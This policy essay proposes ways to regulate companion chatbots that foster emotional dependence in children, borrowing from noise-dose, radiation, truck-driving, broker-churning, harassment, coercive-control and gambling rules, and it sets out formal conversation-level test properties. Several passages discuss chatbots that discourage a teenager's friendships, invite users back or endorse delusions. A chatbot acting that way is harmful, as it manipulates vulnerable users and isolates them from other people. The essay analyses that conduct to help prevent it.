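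For dependence, granting the last of these requests would take little protection away from the public. The harm seldom comes from an isolated error, so a standard aimed at systemic failure would suit it. Giving operators a chance to correct a problem is more concerning. An operator can fix a forbidden phrase within days of a notice, but a regulator may need months of records to establish a pattern, and the child's habits will not disappear when the operator updates the software.

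The attorney general's office says it wants to leave operators room for "innovation and flexibility". Published test scenarios would take away some of that flexibility, but they would give parents and companies each part of what they want. If the department specified a minimum length for test conversations and the failure rate it would question, parents would know that companies had not set their own standard, and companies would know what to build. The other states have no comparable guidance, and Tobey and colleagues expect Colorado's final rules to become a possible reference point for regulators and courts elsewhere, so any vagueness in those rules could spread to other states.

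### A duty about the relationship

Some proposals would place the duty on a chatbot's features instead of its individual replies. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from advocates for children, would impose safety requirements on features "reasonably likely" to cause harms that include compulsive use and emotional dependence in minors. Under such a law, an inspector could ask how a companion chatbot's daily check-ins affect children over a month, even if each message is harmless.

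In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argued for a broader rule that would stop companies from designing products or using data against the best interests of the people who trust them. For a companion chatbot, such a duty would cover the whole relationship. The inspector would ask what the company does when its interests conflict with the child's. For example, the inspector could check whether the companion helps when a teenager says they want to spend less time on the app, or which version the company releases if an experiment shows that one encouraging friendships loses 5% of daily users.

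This approach fits the teenager's case better than any list, but it is also the least certain. A company can dispute what a lonely child's best interests are, sometimes with reason, because a companion may be better than nothing for a child who has no one else. A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. The law could prohibit a company from releasing a version that its own tests show to be worse for children's contact with other people when a safer version is available and its only drawback is lower use. An inspector would need the test results and the record of the decision, both of which the company holds. The law would also have to require the tests, because companies could otherwise avoid the duty by not running them.

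Colorado could come closer to forbidding this by changing a few words of its law. The duty could cover "a response, or a series of responses within or across sessions, that encourages emotional dependence". Operators could then no longer argue that filtering single replies is enough, and the word "encourages" would make the rule about the child's dependence rather than the chatbot's pretended need. Operators would have to test conversations long enough to contain a series, and the department would have to decide how to tell a series that encourages dependence from one that only keeps a lonely child company.

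## How do safety rules limit exposures that add up?

If Colorado extended its duty to a series of responses, someone would have to decide how much cumulative exposure is too much. Workplace regulators have dealt with that question for decades. Someone who works beside a loud machine for forty years can lose their hearing, though a single morning rarely does that damage. US regulators express each noise exposure as a share of a daily allowance and add up the shares, which gives an inspector one number to check. Whether a legislator could do the same for chatbots depends on how regulators arrive at that number.

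### The noise dose

The US rule on workplace noise is 29 CFR 1910.95, which the government's online code of regulations carries as eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure*. It allows eight hours a day at 90 decibels, and every extra 5 decibels halves the permitted time. At a level of $L$ decibels, the permitted time in hours is

$$T = \frac{8}{2^{(L-90)/5}}$$

This gives four hours at 95 decibels, two at 100 and one at 105. When the level changes during a shift, the employer divides the actual time at each level, $C$, by the permitted time and adds the results:

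$$D = 100\left(\frac{C_1}{T_1} + \frac{C_2}{T_2} + \dots + \frac{C_n}{T_n}\right)$$

$D$ is the dose in percent, and a dose above 100 exceeds the limit.

Suppose a worker spends four hours beside a machine at 95 decibels and then four hours beside another at 90. The first period uses all four of the hours allowed at 95 decibels, or 100% of the daily limit, and the second uses four of the eight hours allowed at 90, or 50%. Each period alone is within the limit, but together they reach 150%, the same dose as eight hours at a steady 92.9 decibels. An inspector who checked one machine at a time would find no violation, just as a content check finds none in any single message the companion sends the teenager.

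Above a dose of 100%, the employer must reduce the exposure where feasible, for example with quieter equipment or shorter periods near the machine, and provide hearing protectors if that isn't enough. From 50%, which the regulation calls the action level, the employer must measure exposures, offer annual hearing tests and train workers. The employer keeps the measurements for two years and the hearing tests for as long as the person works there. Workers can see these records and watch the measurements being made.

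### How the method of adding changes the answer

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the federal agency that researches workplace hazards and recommends limits, uses a stricter formula. In NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998), the eight-hour allowance is 85 decibels and every extra 3 decibels halves the permitted time:

$$T_{\text{minutes}} = \frac{480}{2^{(L-85)/3}}$$

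Under this formula, the worker in the example could spend only about 48 minutes at 95 decibels, or two and a half hours at 90. The same shift gives a dose of 663%.

The two formulas differ in the starting level and in the exchange rate, which is the increase in decibels that halves the permitted time. Calculating the dose for all four combinations of starting level and exchange rate separates their effects.

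| Level permitted for eight hours | Time halves every 5 decibels | Time halves every 3 decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 90 decibels | 150% (the legal limit's formula) | 209% |
| 85 decibels | 300% | 663% (the NIOSH formula) |

The choice of formula can even change which of two workers has the higher dose. Suppose one worker spends eight hours at 92 decibels, and another spends one hour at 105 and the rest of the day in quiet. Under the legal formula, the first has a dose of about 132% and the second is exactly at the limit. Under the NIOSH formula, their doses are about 504% and 1,270%, so the second worker has the higher dose. Anyone writing a rule for chatbots would likewise have to decide how to weigh a month of mild flattery against one night of endorsing a delusion.

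The argument for the 3-decibel rate comes from physics. A 3-decibel increase doubles the sound energy, so the formula treats equal amounts of energy as equally harmful. The 5-decibel rate assumes that workers' ears partly recover during breaks in the noise. Some animal experiments support this, but NIOSH points out that breaks in real factories are less quiet and less regular than those in the experiments. It traces the 5-decibel rate to the 1960s, when experts simplified complicated tables for intermittent noise in several steps so that employers could use them. NIOSH itself recommended 5 decibels in 1972 but changed its position after reviewing later studies.

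Researchers can settle the exchange rate with better evidence, but regulators still have to decide how much hearing loss to accept. NIOSH estimates that 40 years of exposure at its recommended limit would cause hearing impairment in 8% of workers, beyond those who would have developed it anyway, compared with 25% at the legal limit. Exposure within either limit can therefore still harm some workers.

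### Radiation, and the duty to stay below the limit

A noise dose resets to zero each day. Radiation limits cover a longer period because regulators assume that each dose adds to the cancer risk from earlier ones. Under eCFR's *Occupational Dose Limits*, most adult radiation workers may receive up to 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year. Minors may receive a tenth of that.

These units combine very different exposures. Inhaled radioactive dust may irradiate the lungs, while a source across the room irradiates the whole body. In 1991, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a measure called effective dose, which weights each exposure by its risk so that the two can be added. Workers who need monitoring typically wear a personal dosimeter, a small device that records external radiation, and employers estimate internal doses separately.

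The period over which a limit applies is also a policy choice. While the NRC was preparing its 1991 rules, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent expert body, reduced its recommended limit to 20 millisieverts a year averaged over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. The NRC kept its limit at 50 a year. Over five years, a worker could receive 250 millisieverts under the American limit but only 100 under the international recommendation. The American rules set a lifetime cap, but it applies to special exposures that an employer authorizes in exceptional situations and to doses above the ordinary limits.

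NRC licensees have had to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a duty known as ALARA, as well as under the limit. This duty follows from the linear no-threshold model, on which the NRC bases its rules. Under that model, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) explains, harm is directly proportional to exposure and no dose is completely safe.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed to remove that duty and keep the dose limits. It was responding to a presidential order to reconsider the model and the duty as part of a plan to expand nuclear power. The agency argued that the duty was too subjective, that nobody could tell when a licensee had done enough, and that inspectors could enforce it inconsistently. In 2021 it had defended the same duty, explaining that licensees had to take reasonable measures but did not have to reach the lowest possible dose.

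Fortune (2026) describes the replacement as a "graded approach," with precautions that get stricter as doses approach the limits, and reports that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC is weakening protection even though it confirmed the science behind the model. The NRC plans to publish the final rule on February 17, 2027, according to a Nuclear Innovation Alliance schedule (2026).

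Radiation inspectors have an agreed unit and reliable instruments, and they still disagree about when a dose is as low as it reasonably should be. An inspector applying Colorado's "reasonable measures" to a companion chatbot would have no such unit or instruments. The critics are right that a limit alone gives an employer little reason to reduce a dose that is already legal. Requiring fixed precautions at several levels below the limit, like the noise rule's action level, could preserve some of the incentive that an open-ended duty provides and would be easier to enforce.

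### Drivers' hours

The rules for truck drivers use a much simpler unit, hours. In the United States, a driver carrying goods may drive for up to 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty. The driving must take place within 14 hours of starting work, and ordinary breaks do not stop that clock. New York's chatbot reminder rule has no such provision about breaks.

Drivers also have a limit of 60 hours on duty in any seven consecutive days, or 70 in eight, depending on the company's schedule. This window moves forward each day, adding the new day's hours and dropping the oldest day's. A fixed period, by contrast, allows a large exposure just before it ends and another just after. Under an annual radiation limit, for example, a worker could in principle receive a full year's dose in December and another in January. California's two-hour daily limit for children could have the same weakness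 if each day starts at midnight, since a child could use two hours before midnight and two more after.

For decades, truck drivers recorded their hours on paper. They could write down a rest that never happened or keep a second logbook for inspectors. Since December 2017, most drivers who have to keep logs have needed an electronic device connected to the engine that records when the truck moves. This makes hidden driving much harder, but the record still depends on the driver to enter whether time spent parked was rest or work, such as loading.

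### What a dose rule needs

All three systems depend on the same five elements. Chatbot providers already have some of these elements for time, but far fewer for the content of conversations.

| What the rule needs | Noise | Radiation | Truck driving | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unit | Percent of the daily allowance | Rem or millisieverts | Hours | Minutes, but no agreed unit for content |
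| An instrument | Sound meter or dosimeter | Personal dosimeter and internal measurements | Electronic log | Server logs for time, model graders for content |
| An averaging period | One day | One year | Rolling windows of hours and days | No established period |
| A dose-response relation | Hearing loss against level and years of exposure | Cancer risk, estimated largely from higher doses | Fatigue against hours | None that supports a limit |
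| A record holder | Employer | Employer, including doses from other jobs | Driver and trucking company | Each provider, for its own product |

A chatbot provider can measure exposure time better than many factories can, because its servers already record when each message arrives. Limits on hours work for drivers because almost everyone gets tired after enough time at the wheel, but the effect of time with a chatbot may depend more on how a person uses it. If one teenager confides only in a companion chatbot and another uses it to rehearse conversations with classmates, a limit on minutes would treat them the same as long as both spend 40 minutes a day.

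### Could an auditor measure validation in decibels?

A closer copy of the noise rule would measure how strongly the chatbot validates the user as well as for how long. Each reply would need a strength score, and the formula would need an exchange rate between strength and time. A model grader could produce the scores, but employers have to calibrate their noise instruments against a reference, and none exists for validation. Someone would first have to assemble a set of conversations whose scores experts accept. Even then, the grader's scores might often differ from human ratings, as the labels from Mehta and colleagues' model did.

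The noise formula also assumes that more exposure is always worse. The warmest chatbot tested by Kirk and colleagues did not produce the most attachment, so a dose based on warmth would rank some versions in the wrong order. Validation might behave differently, but nobody has established that it does. Some validation is also good for people, such as telling a bullied child that the bullying was wrong.

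Four hours at 95 decibels followed by four at 90 gives the same noise dose as the reverse order. A cumulative score for conversations would need to account for order as well as amount. One chatbot might endorse a user's theory about a neighbor and then, over 20 turns, help the user to doubt it. Another might begin with doubts and end with full endorsement. If their replies had the same scores in opposite order, a simple sum would give both conversations the same dose, although only the second shows escalating validation.

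### People who are more easily harmed

Some workers lose hearing at noise exposures that leave colleagues unharmed, so noise rules require employers to test workers individually. Once a worker's exposure reaches the action level, the employer normally has six months to record a baseline and must then repeat the test every year. If average hearing at three specified pitches worsens by 10 decibels or more in either ear, the employer must tell the worker within 21 days. The employer must also fit or refit hearing protectors unless a physician finds that the loss is unrelated to work.

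A chatbot provider could copy the method by asking consenting adults the same few questions about loneliness and time with friends when they sign up and every few months afterwards. It would compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones, so it wouldn't need a general cutoff for dependence. But loneliness has many causes besides the chatbot. Hearing tests have a similar problem because age also affects hearing. The noise rule lets employers adjust the results for age, but NIOSH considers that adjustment unscientific. A worse loneliness score would be a good reason to offer help or examine the chatbot's behavior, but weak evidence that the provider broke a rule.

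Regulators can also set a stricter limit for a whole group, as the radiation rules do for minors, whose limit is a tenth of the adult one. This is simpler and avoids questionnaires about a child's mental state. However, it doesn't protect vulnerable adults, and if the adult limit is arbitrary, a limit set as a fraction of it is arbitrary too.

### Exposure spread over several companies

Radiation workers often change employers, so an employer must reduce a worker's allowance for the year by any occupational dose received elsewhere. Under an annual limit of 5 rem, a worker who received 3 rem in one job can receive only 2 rem in the next. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 32* includes the same requirement.

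Under California's chatbot limit, each operator counts only its own products, so a child's use of different companies' chatbots is not added together. To close that gap the way the radiation rules do, companies would have to exchange records of what each child used and for how long. The resulting shared register of children's chatbot habits could be an intrusion worse than the problem it solves.

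A better model is the dosimeter itself, which measures the radiation that reaches a worker from any source. The nearest equivalent is the child's phone, whose operating system could add up the time spent in every chatbot app and keep the total on the device, without sharing it with any of the companies. It would miss time on a school laptop or a friend's tablet, and it would have difficulty counting time with a chatbot built into a game. It could also only count time, which is a poor measure of exposure.

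### Why not set a number now and revise it later?

Supporters of a numerical limit can point out that regulators set limits on noise and radiation before the science was certain. The 140-decibel ceiling for sudden sounds came from a 1966 report, and a later researcher whom NIOSH cites called it "little more than a guess." Experiments on chinchillas eventually suggested a similar figure. When the NRC revised its radiation limits in 1991, it acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, and it adopted the linear model as a matter of policy.

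Noise and radiation limits are a good answer to anyone who demands proof before any regulation, but the regulators who set them had evidence that chatbot regulators lack. They knew that loud noise destroys hearing and that high doses of radiation cause cancer, and they were mostly unsure about the effects of lower exposures. It isn't clear that more minutes of chatbot use are worse for the average user at all. Any harm may also be hard to measure. According to the NRC, about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, so a few extra deaths from low doses of radiation are almost impossible to detect. Loneliness is common too, so a small increase caused by chatbots would be similarly hard to detect.

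A legal limit can also last much longer than people expect when they plan to revise it later. Expert recommendations changed as evidence improved, but the binding limits hardly moved. The Labor Department issued the 90-decibel limit with its 5-decibel exchange rate for federal contractors in 1969, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration later adopted it for general industry. NIOSH recommended 85 decibels in 1972 and a 3-decibel exchange rate in 1998. Regulators added the action level and hearing tests in the 1980s, but the 90-decibel limit and 5-decibel rate were still in force in June 2026. The NRC's 5-rem limit has also stayed in place despite several attempts to raise or lower it.

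Protective measures can also make a numerical limit harder to correct. NIOSH based its 1998 risk estimates on 1,172 hearing tests from surveys done between 1968 and 1971. It could not find suitable newer data, partly because so many workers had begun wearing hearing protectors that researchers could no longer easily relate noise levels to hearing loss. Similarly, if every chatbot for minors has the same time limit, researchers will have few ways to learn what a different limit would do. A legislature that sets a time limit should therefore give it an expiry date and let researchers test alternatives before then, with parents' consent.

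The action level is probably the most useful part of the noise rule for chatbots. Setting a threshold for a closer check requires much less evidence than setting one above which further use is illegal, because getting it wrong does less harm. A legislature could choose a level of use over a rolling four weeks at which the provider must check how its chatbot has been behaving toward that user. Some people who reached it would be well. If the teenager with the companion reached it, the provider would have to find out whether the chatbot had ever suggested talking to anyone else, and nobody would first have to prove that the hours themselves had done harm.

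## How does the law judge a pattern whose single acts look harmless?

If heavy use prompts a check on how a companion chatbot has treated a teenager, someone has to judge a history in which each message may look acceptable on its own. Courts and regulators already judge such histories in other fields. A US stockbroker can break the rules through a series of trades that are each defensible, and an employer can break the law through months of remarks that would not individually support a lawsuit. In England and Wales, a pattern of controlling behavior toward a partner or relative is a crime. British gambling companies must notice when a customer's betting is becoming harmful and step in.

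### Trades that are excessive only together

A broker who earns a commission on every trade has a reason to recommend too many. Advice to swap one company's shares for another's may be sound, but the commissions on thirty swaps can use up the account. eCFR's *Regulation best interest* therefore requires US brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that the trades they recommend are not excessive as a series, even if each one would serve the customer "when viewed in isolation". Colorado's chatbot law, whose duty concerns "a response", has no equivalent clause.

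The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, relies on two figures that FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) defines. The turnover rate is the number of times a year that purchases replace the customer's own money in the account. The cost-to-equity ratio is the return the customer needs just to cover commissions and other expenses. For a period of $m$ months, the annual figures are

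$$\text{turnover} = \frac{\text{total purchases}}{\text{average account value}} \times \frac{12}{m}, \qquad \text{cost-to-equity} = \frac{\text{total costs}}{\text{average account value}} \times \frac{12}{m}$$

A turnover of six, or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20%, generally indicates excessive trading.

FINRA's *Order Accepting Offer of Settlement* (2026) gives the figures for 20 accounts at Reid & Rudiger, a small New York firm. One belonged to a customer born in 1944, for whom the broker made 21 trades between February 2018 and March 2019. The account was worth $14,228.17 on average, and the trades cost $18,522.83, including interest on borrowed money. Over 14 calendar months, that gives

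$$\frac{18{,}522.83}{14{,}228.17} \times \frac{12}{14} = 111.59\%$$

The customer's money had to more than double in a year to break even. Turnover was 17.09, which implies purchases of about $284,000. The shares rose by about $2,200 overall, but after costs the customer lost $16,349.56.

The firm reviewed trades one at a time. When reviewing commissions, one supervisor checked only that selling one holding and buying the next cost no more than 5% of the amount involved. Every swap could pass that check, yet at an annual turnover of 17, commissions could still reach about 85% of the account's value in a year. A filter that scores each of a companion chatbot's messages separately can miss a harmful pattern in the same way.

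### Warning levels that allow exceptions

FINRA's two figures are warning levels, so trading can be excessive below them or acceptable above them. Regulators have found a cost-to-equity ratio of 8.7% excessive for customers with conservative aims. In another case, a disciplinary panel accepted a turnover rate of 9.6 because the customers wanted to speculate and could afford to lose. In practice, a high figure works much like a presumption. The broker needs a good explanation, but FINRA still has to prove that the trading was excessive for that customer.

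Judges and regulators arrived at these levels by deciding cases, whereas noise limits rest on studies of hearing loss. A federal appeals court was already treating a turnover of six as excessive in 1980. A chatbot regulator could begin the same way, deciding its first cases on their full facts and publishing the same few measurements each time, such as how often the chatbot discouraged contact with other people. Once there were enough decisions to compare, it could set warning levels. That would take years, but the regulator wouldn't have to invent a number at the start.

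FINRA does not have to prove a bad motive to establish excessive trading. According to its announcement of the Reid & Rudiger case, excessive trading is called churning only when it involves intent to defraud or reckless disregard for the customer. In that case, FINRA found excessive trading in all 20 accounts but churning in only eight. A chatbot law could use the same two levels, with an ordinary violation for the pattern and a more serious one for a company that knew about it and continued.

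FINRA also used to have to prove that the broker effectively controlled the account. When it proposed dropping this requirement, FINRA explained that customers in effect had to admit that they couldn't evaluate the advice for themselves. Since June 2020, it has been enough to prove that the broker recommended the trades. Chatbot laws should likewise not require proof that the user could not resist the chatbot. Otherwise, a teenager would have to testify to being unable to resist, and the provider would respond that nobody forced them to open the app.

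Good indicators help only if supervisors act on them, however. FINRA's examiners told Reid & Rudiger in March 2018 that its daily reviews would miss problem patterns "over time", and listed 15 accounts above both warning levels. One of the founders later traded seven of those accounts excessively. The supervisors flagged no accounts in nearly six years, and FINRA expelled the firm and barred its founders only in June 2026. The firm and its staff settled without admitting or denying the findings. Because of the expulsion and the bars, FINRA did not order the firm or the founders to repay customers.

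FINRA brought 21 formal actions under the best-interest rule in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 44 in 2025, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Reg BI Cases Keep Increasing* (2026). Those totals include violations other than excessive trading, and they can't show whether excessive trading has become rarer.

### All the circumstances

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination at work. An employer can violate it through discriminatory conduct "sufficiently severe or pervasive" to create an abusive working environment. This standard doesn't involve calculating a ratio, but a single offensive remark is normally not enough.

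Teresa Harris was a manager at an equipment rental company. The company's president repeatedly insulted her for being a woman, often in front of colleagues, and made sexual innuendos. She complained in August 1987, and he apologized and promised to stop. He started again in September, and she quit on October 1. The trial court called it a close case but ruled against her because it found the conduct was not severe enough to seriously affect her psychological well-being.

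In *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the requirement that an employee prove serious psychological harm. They held that the law applies "before the harassing conduct leads to a nervous breakdown". A court must look at all the circumstances, which may include how frequent and severe the conduct was, whether it was threatening or humiliating, and whether it unreasonably interfered with the employee's work. Psychological harm counts as evidence, but no single factor is essential.

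A similar test would let a regulator act on a companion's conduct before a child became ill. But *Harris* requires both that a reasonable person would find the environment abusive and that the victim did. The teenager likes the companion, and a user may be grateful to a chatbot that endorses their delusion. A legislature adapting the test to chatbots would have to remove the requirement that the user found the conduct abusive and rely only on the reasonable person's view.

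Harassment law is also an imperfect comparison because it adds up small wrongs. Most of the remarks to Harris were wrong in themselves, whereas the companion's messages are kind. The broker rule is closer on this point because it applies even when each trade, taken alone, serves the customer.

The justices conceded that their test was not "mathematically precise". Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the result, complained that it left "virtually unguided juries" to decide what conduct was bad enough. He thought juries would have more guidance if interference with work were the decisive factor, but found no basis for that in the statute. Ruth Bader Ginsburg wanted the inquiry to focus mainly on that factor, and noted that an employee need not prove that productivity fell, only that the harassment made the job harder.

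Unlike Scalia, legislators writing a new law can choose a decisive factor. For companion chatbots, that factor could be whether the chatbot's conduct made it harder for the user to keep up relationships with other people. An investigator could look for plans the user dropped after the chatbot encouraged them to stay and talk, and would not have to prove that the user ended up with fewer friends.

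### When does a pattern begin and end?

Time limits are a particular problem for harms that build slowly. An American employee must generally file a discrimination complaint within 180 or 300 days of the discriminatory act, depending on the state. Abner Morgan filed his in February 1995, over treatment at the rail company Amtrak that he said began when it hired him in 1990.

In *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court divided an employee's allegations into two kinds. A dismissal or a refused promotion is a discrete act, and each one starts its own filing period. The acts that make up a hostile environment form one unlawful practice, so a complaint is on time if any one of them falls within the filing period, and the court can then consider them all. Only five of the nine justices joined this part of the decision.

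The opinion gives the example of an employee who suffers harassment on days 1 to 100 and again on day 401. A complaint about day 401 can also cover the earlier acts if they belong to the same pattern, but not if the act on day 401 is unrelated or the employer did something in between that ended the pattern. An employer can also object if the employee delayed unreasonably and the delay damaged the employer's defense.

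If each chatbot message had its own deadline for complaints, a parent who discovered the problem after a year could complain only about the most recent months. By then the teenager might have stopped mentioning friends, leaving the companion little to discourage. Under the approach in *Morgan*, the complaint could also cover the first months, when the habit formed.

Model updates make it harder to decide when a pattern has ended. Suppose the provider replaces the language model in the sixth month, and the companion keeps its name, its manner and its memories of the teenager. The provider could argue that the update ended one pattern and began another. A legislature should write into the law that an update ends a pattern only if it corrected the conduct, since providers replace models often and each replacement would otherwise start a new pattern.

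### What the provider ought to have known

Under section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, a person in England or Wales commits an offence by "repeatedly or continuously" behaving in a controlling or coercive way toward a partner, former partner or relative. The behavior is an offence only if it has a serious effect on the victim and the offender knows or ought to know that it will. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. According to the *Controlling or coercive behaviour statutory guidance* that accompanied it, the offence closed a gap in the law on patterns of behavior in continuing relationships.

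The Act sets no minimum number of incidents for "repeatedly", but it defines a serious effect fairly closely. The victim must either fear violence on at least two occasions or suffer serious alarm or distress that substantially harms their usual daily activities. The effect on daily activities would be a useful test for chatbots, because a parent or teacher can describe missed school, lost sleep and abandoned hobbies. But the requirement of alarm or distress would exclude the many dependent users who find the chatbot comforting.

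What a person "ought to know" is what a reasonable person with the same information would know, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. This matters a great deal for chatbots because a companion chatbot's provider may hold three months of the teenager's messages, although perhaps no employee has read them. The provider would say that it didn't know about the pattern. Under the Act's wording, a prosecutor could reply that the provider had the information and that a reasonable person would have seen the pattern.

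Under this standard alone, though, a company benefits from holding less information. The Reid & Rudiger case offers a possible remedy. The firm's compliance officer knew that its trade processor offered reports showing both ratios, but she never ordered them. FINRA found that she knew or should have known how important the ratios were, and treated the failure to use them as a breach of the duty to supervise. FINRA also advises firms to give supervisors tools that identify high-ratio accounts and guidance on what to do next.

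A chatbot law could require providers to calculate a few specified indicators for each long-term user. A provider would then either know what the indicators showed or be in breach of the law for not calculating them. It could still delete old messages to protect privacy, as long as it kept the indicators.

Section 76 also includes a defense for people who believed they were acting in the victim's best interests and whose behavior was reasonable in the circumstances, unless they made the victim fear violence. Once the defendant produces enough evidence to raise the issue, the prosecution has to disprove the defense beyond reasonable doubt. A chatbot law needs a similar defense to protect a companion chatbot that talked every evening with a grieving child. But a regulator would be seeking a fine rather than imprisonment, and the provider has the best evidence of how its product affects users,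 so it would be fair to make the provider prove the defense.

A rule about patterns should supplement rules about single acts, not replace them. In *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to put all the relevant evidence before the court, including earlier allegations that nobody pursued. It also stresses charging individual incidents, especially serious ones, alongside the pattern. Likewise, a chatbot reply that encourages suicide should count both as a violation and as evidence of a longer pattern.

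### A duty to notice and step in

British gambling rules require the company to act while a pattern is still forming, whereas broker, harassment and coercion cases mostly reach a judge or regulator after the damage is done. The Gambling Commission, which licenses operators in Great Britain, strengthened these rules for online gambling in 2022 and 2023. From the day a customer opens an account, the operator must monitor indicators that include spending, changes in spending, time spent gambling and what the customer tells its staff.

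The operator must match its response to the signs of harm. When the signs are strong, it must stop marketing to that customer, stop offering them new bonuses, and take automated action. An employee then reviews that action, and the customer can contest it. Afterwards, the operator must check whether its response changed the customer's behavior and whether its whole approach works.

Online gambling resembles chatbot use in that one small bet harms almost nobody, most customers are fine, and the company holds a complete record. Under China's chatbot law, a provider with a poor detector finds few dependent users to notify. British gambling rules partly address this problem by requiring operators to compare the number of customers they contact with the published rate of problem gambling. If that rate were 2% and an operator contacted only 0.1% of its customers, it would need an explanation. Chatbot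 regulators have no agreed rate of dependence, so they would have to commission surveys before they could require the same comparison.

In August 2022, Entain, which owns the betting brands Ladbrokes and Coral, agreed to pay £17 million over failures to protect customers and prevent money laundering. One online customer deposited more than £230,000 over 18 months and often gambled for long periods overnight, but the company contacted them only once, by chat. A regulator can establish such a failure from the operator's records of deposits, hours and contacts, without diagnosing the customer.

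A Norwegian trial published by Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues in 2019 suggests that contact helps. They randomly assigned some of the customers with the largest losses at Norway's state gambling company to a phone call about their spending, a letter or no contact. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses, calculated from the amounts staked, fell by 29% after a call, 15% after a letter and 3% without contact. Some customers may have moved their betting to other companies. The trial tested a careful intervention by a state company, whereas a British operator loses revenue when an intervention succeeds. The Commission had already penalized Entain's group before 2022, so fines don't guarantee compliance.

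Intervention is also riskier with chatbots than with gambling. A gambler whose account is closed at least keeps their money, but a lonely teenager whose companion disappears may lose the only one they confide in. The provider should therefore start with the equivalent of stopping a gambler's bonuses, which is to switch off messages that invite the teenager back and have the companion ask more about the people the teenager mentions. It should suspend the account only as a last resort, if at all.

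### What if nobody intended the pattern?

A broker's gain is easy to find because the firm's accounts record every commission. A controlling partner's purpose often shows in threats or surveillance. The companion chatbot's promise to always be there shows no comparable purpose, and its developers may never have wanted a child to become isolated. The company's gain can also be unclear. An app that charges by the message earns more from heavy use, but one with a flat monthly fee earns the same from a thousand messages as from ten while paying more for computing, and it profits mainly if the user renews.

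Neither the rule against excessive trading nor section 76 requires proof that anyone intended harm, so this obstacle is smaller than it seems. Deciding what counts as too much is harder. FINRA judges trading against the customer's investment profile, which records their aims, finances and tolerance for risk, and nearly every customer wants to end up with more money. Chatbot users want different things, and some want the kind of company that a regulator might regard as dependence.

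A companion app could ask adult users about their aims when they sign up and again every few months. If someone wanted to practice for meeting people, an auditor could check whether the chatbot had helped. Someone else might choose "company", but that choice shouldn't excuse everything the chatbot does afterward. Most of the Reid & Rudiger customers had "speculation" on file as their objective, often with "maximum risk". FINRA found that accepting investment risk did not mean agreeing to costs that made a profit virtually impossible. Similarly, a user who wants company has not agreed to a chatbot that discourages every other friendship.

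For a child, the law would have to set the aim, for example that the product should not make it harder for the child to form and keep relationships with other people. The table adapts the tools from these older laws to the teenager's companion chatbot.

| Tool | Where it exists now | Version for the companion |
|---|---|---|
| A warning level that calls for an explanation | Brokers' turnover and cost ratios | The teenager mentions being lonely 20 times in four weeks, and the companion never suggests contacting anyone |
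| Judgment of the whole record | Hostile work environment | Every session with the same persona counts, including those before a model update |
| Constructive knowledge | Section 76 and brokers' supervision | The provider is responsible for what the required indicators would show |
| A duty to intervene and evaluate | British gambling | The provider stops inviting the teenager back, changes the companion's replies and checks the indicator again a month later |

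The figure of 20 is an illustration. If the teenager's history reached such a level, the provider could show that the companion had suggested calling a cousin in the first week and the teenager had asked it to stop, or that the teenager was already seeing a school counselor. If the provider had no such explanation and had done nothing, a regulator could find a violation without identifying a single bad message or proving what caused the teenager's loneliness.

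## How can a property of a whole conversation be stated so that it can be tested?

The warning level suggested for the teenager's companion was 20 mentions of loneliness in four weeks without one suggestion to contact anyone. An inspector could check that because it specifies which events to count, which response is missing and over what period. The rule "The companion must not isolate the child" specifies none of these. Computer scientists do something similar in runtime verification, where they check the record of a running system against a precisely stated property. Most of the conduct rules proposed for long conversations can be written as one of seven such properties. Writing the rules this way also shows which ones a provider could satisfy without improving its chatbot.

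### Seven forms of rule

Let $u_t$ be the user's message at turn $t$ and $r_t$ the chatbot's reply. The history $h_t$ contains everything up to and including the message that the chatbot is answering, and each reply gets a score given that history:

$$h_t = (u_1, r_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, u_t), \qquad s_t = s(r_t \mid h_t)$$

The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures one quality, such as how strongly the reply validates the user's view. A human rater or a model grader could assign the score. Some rules also need yes-or-no labels. Let $a_t = 1$ when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a mention of suicide, and $b_t = 1$ when the reply contains the response the rule requires.

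| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No reply may score above $c$ | $s_t \le c$ for every $t$ |
| Required response | The response must come within $k$ turns of a trigger | If $a_t = 1$, then $b_{t+j} = 1$ for some $j$ from 0 to $k$ |
| Maximum rate | Of any $w$ consecutive replies, at most $n$ may score above $c$ | $\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[s_i > c] \le n$ for every $t \ge w$ |
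| Maximum rise | The last $m$ replies may average at most $d$ more than the first $m$ | $\bar{s}_{\text{last}} - \bar{s}_{\text{first}} \le d$ |
| Cumulative score with decay | A running total, in which older replies count for less, may not exceed $B$ | $A_t = \gamma A_{t-1} + s_t \le B$, with $A_0 = 0$ |
| Time to first failure | The first reply above $c$ may not come by turn $k$ | $T > k$, where $T = \min\{t : s_t > c\}$ |
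| Recovery | Within $k$ turns of a reply above $c$, scores must fall to $g$ or lower and stay there for $m$ turns | If $s_t > c$, then for some $j$ from 1 to $k$, $s_{t+j}, \dots, s_{t+j+m-1} \le g$ |

The expression $\mathbf{1}[s_i > c]$ equals 1 when the score is above $c$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the offending replies. The number $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly older replies lose weight. The daily noise dose is a cumulative score without decay. Colorado's duty about "a response" resembles a ban.

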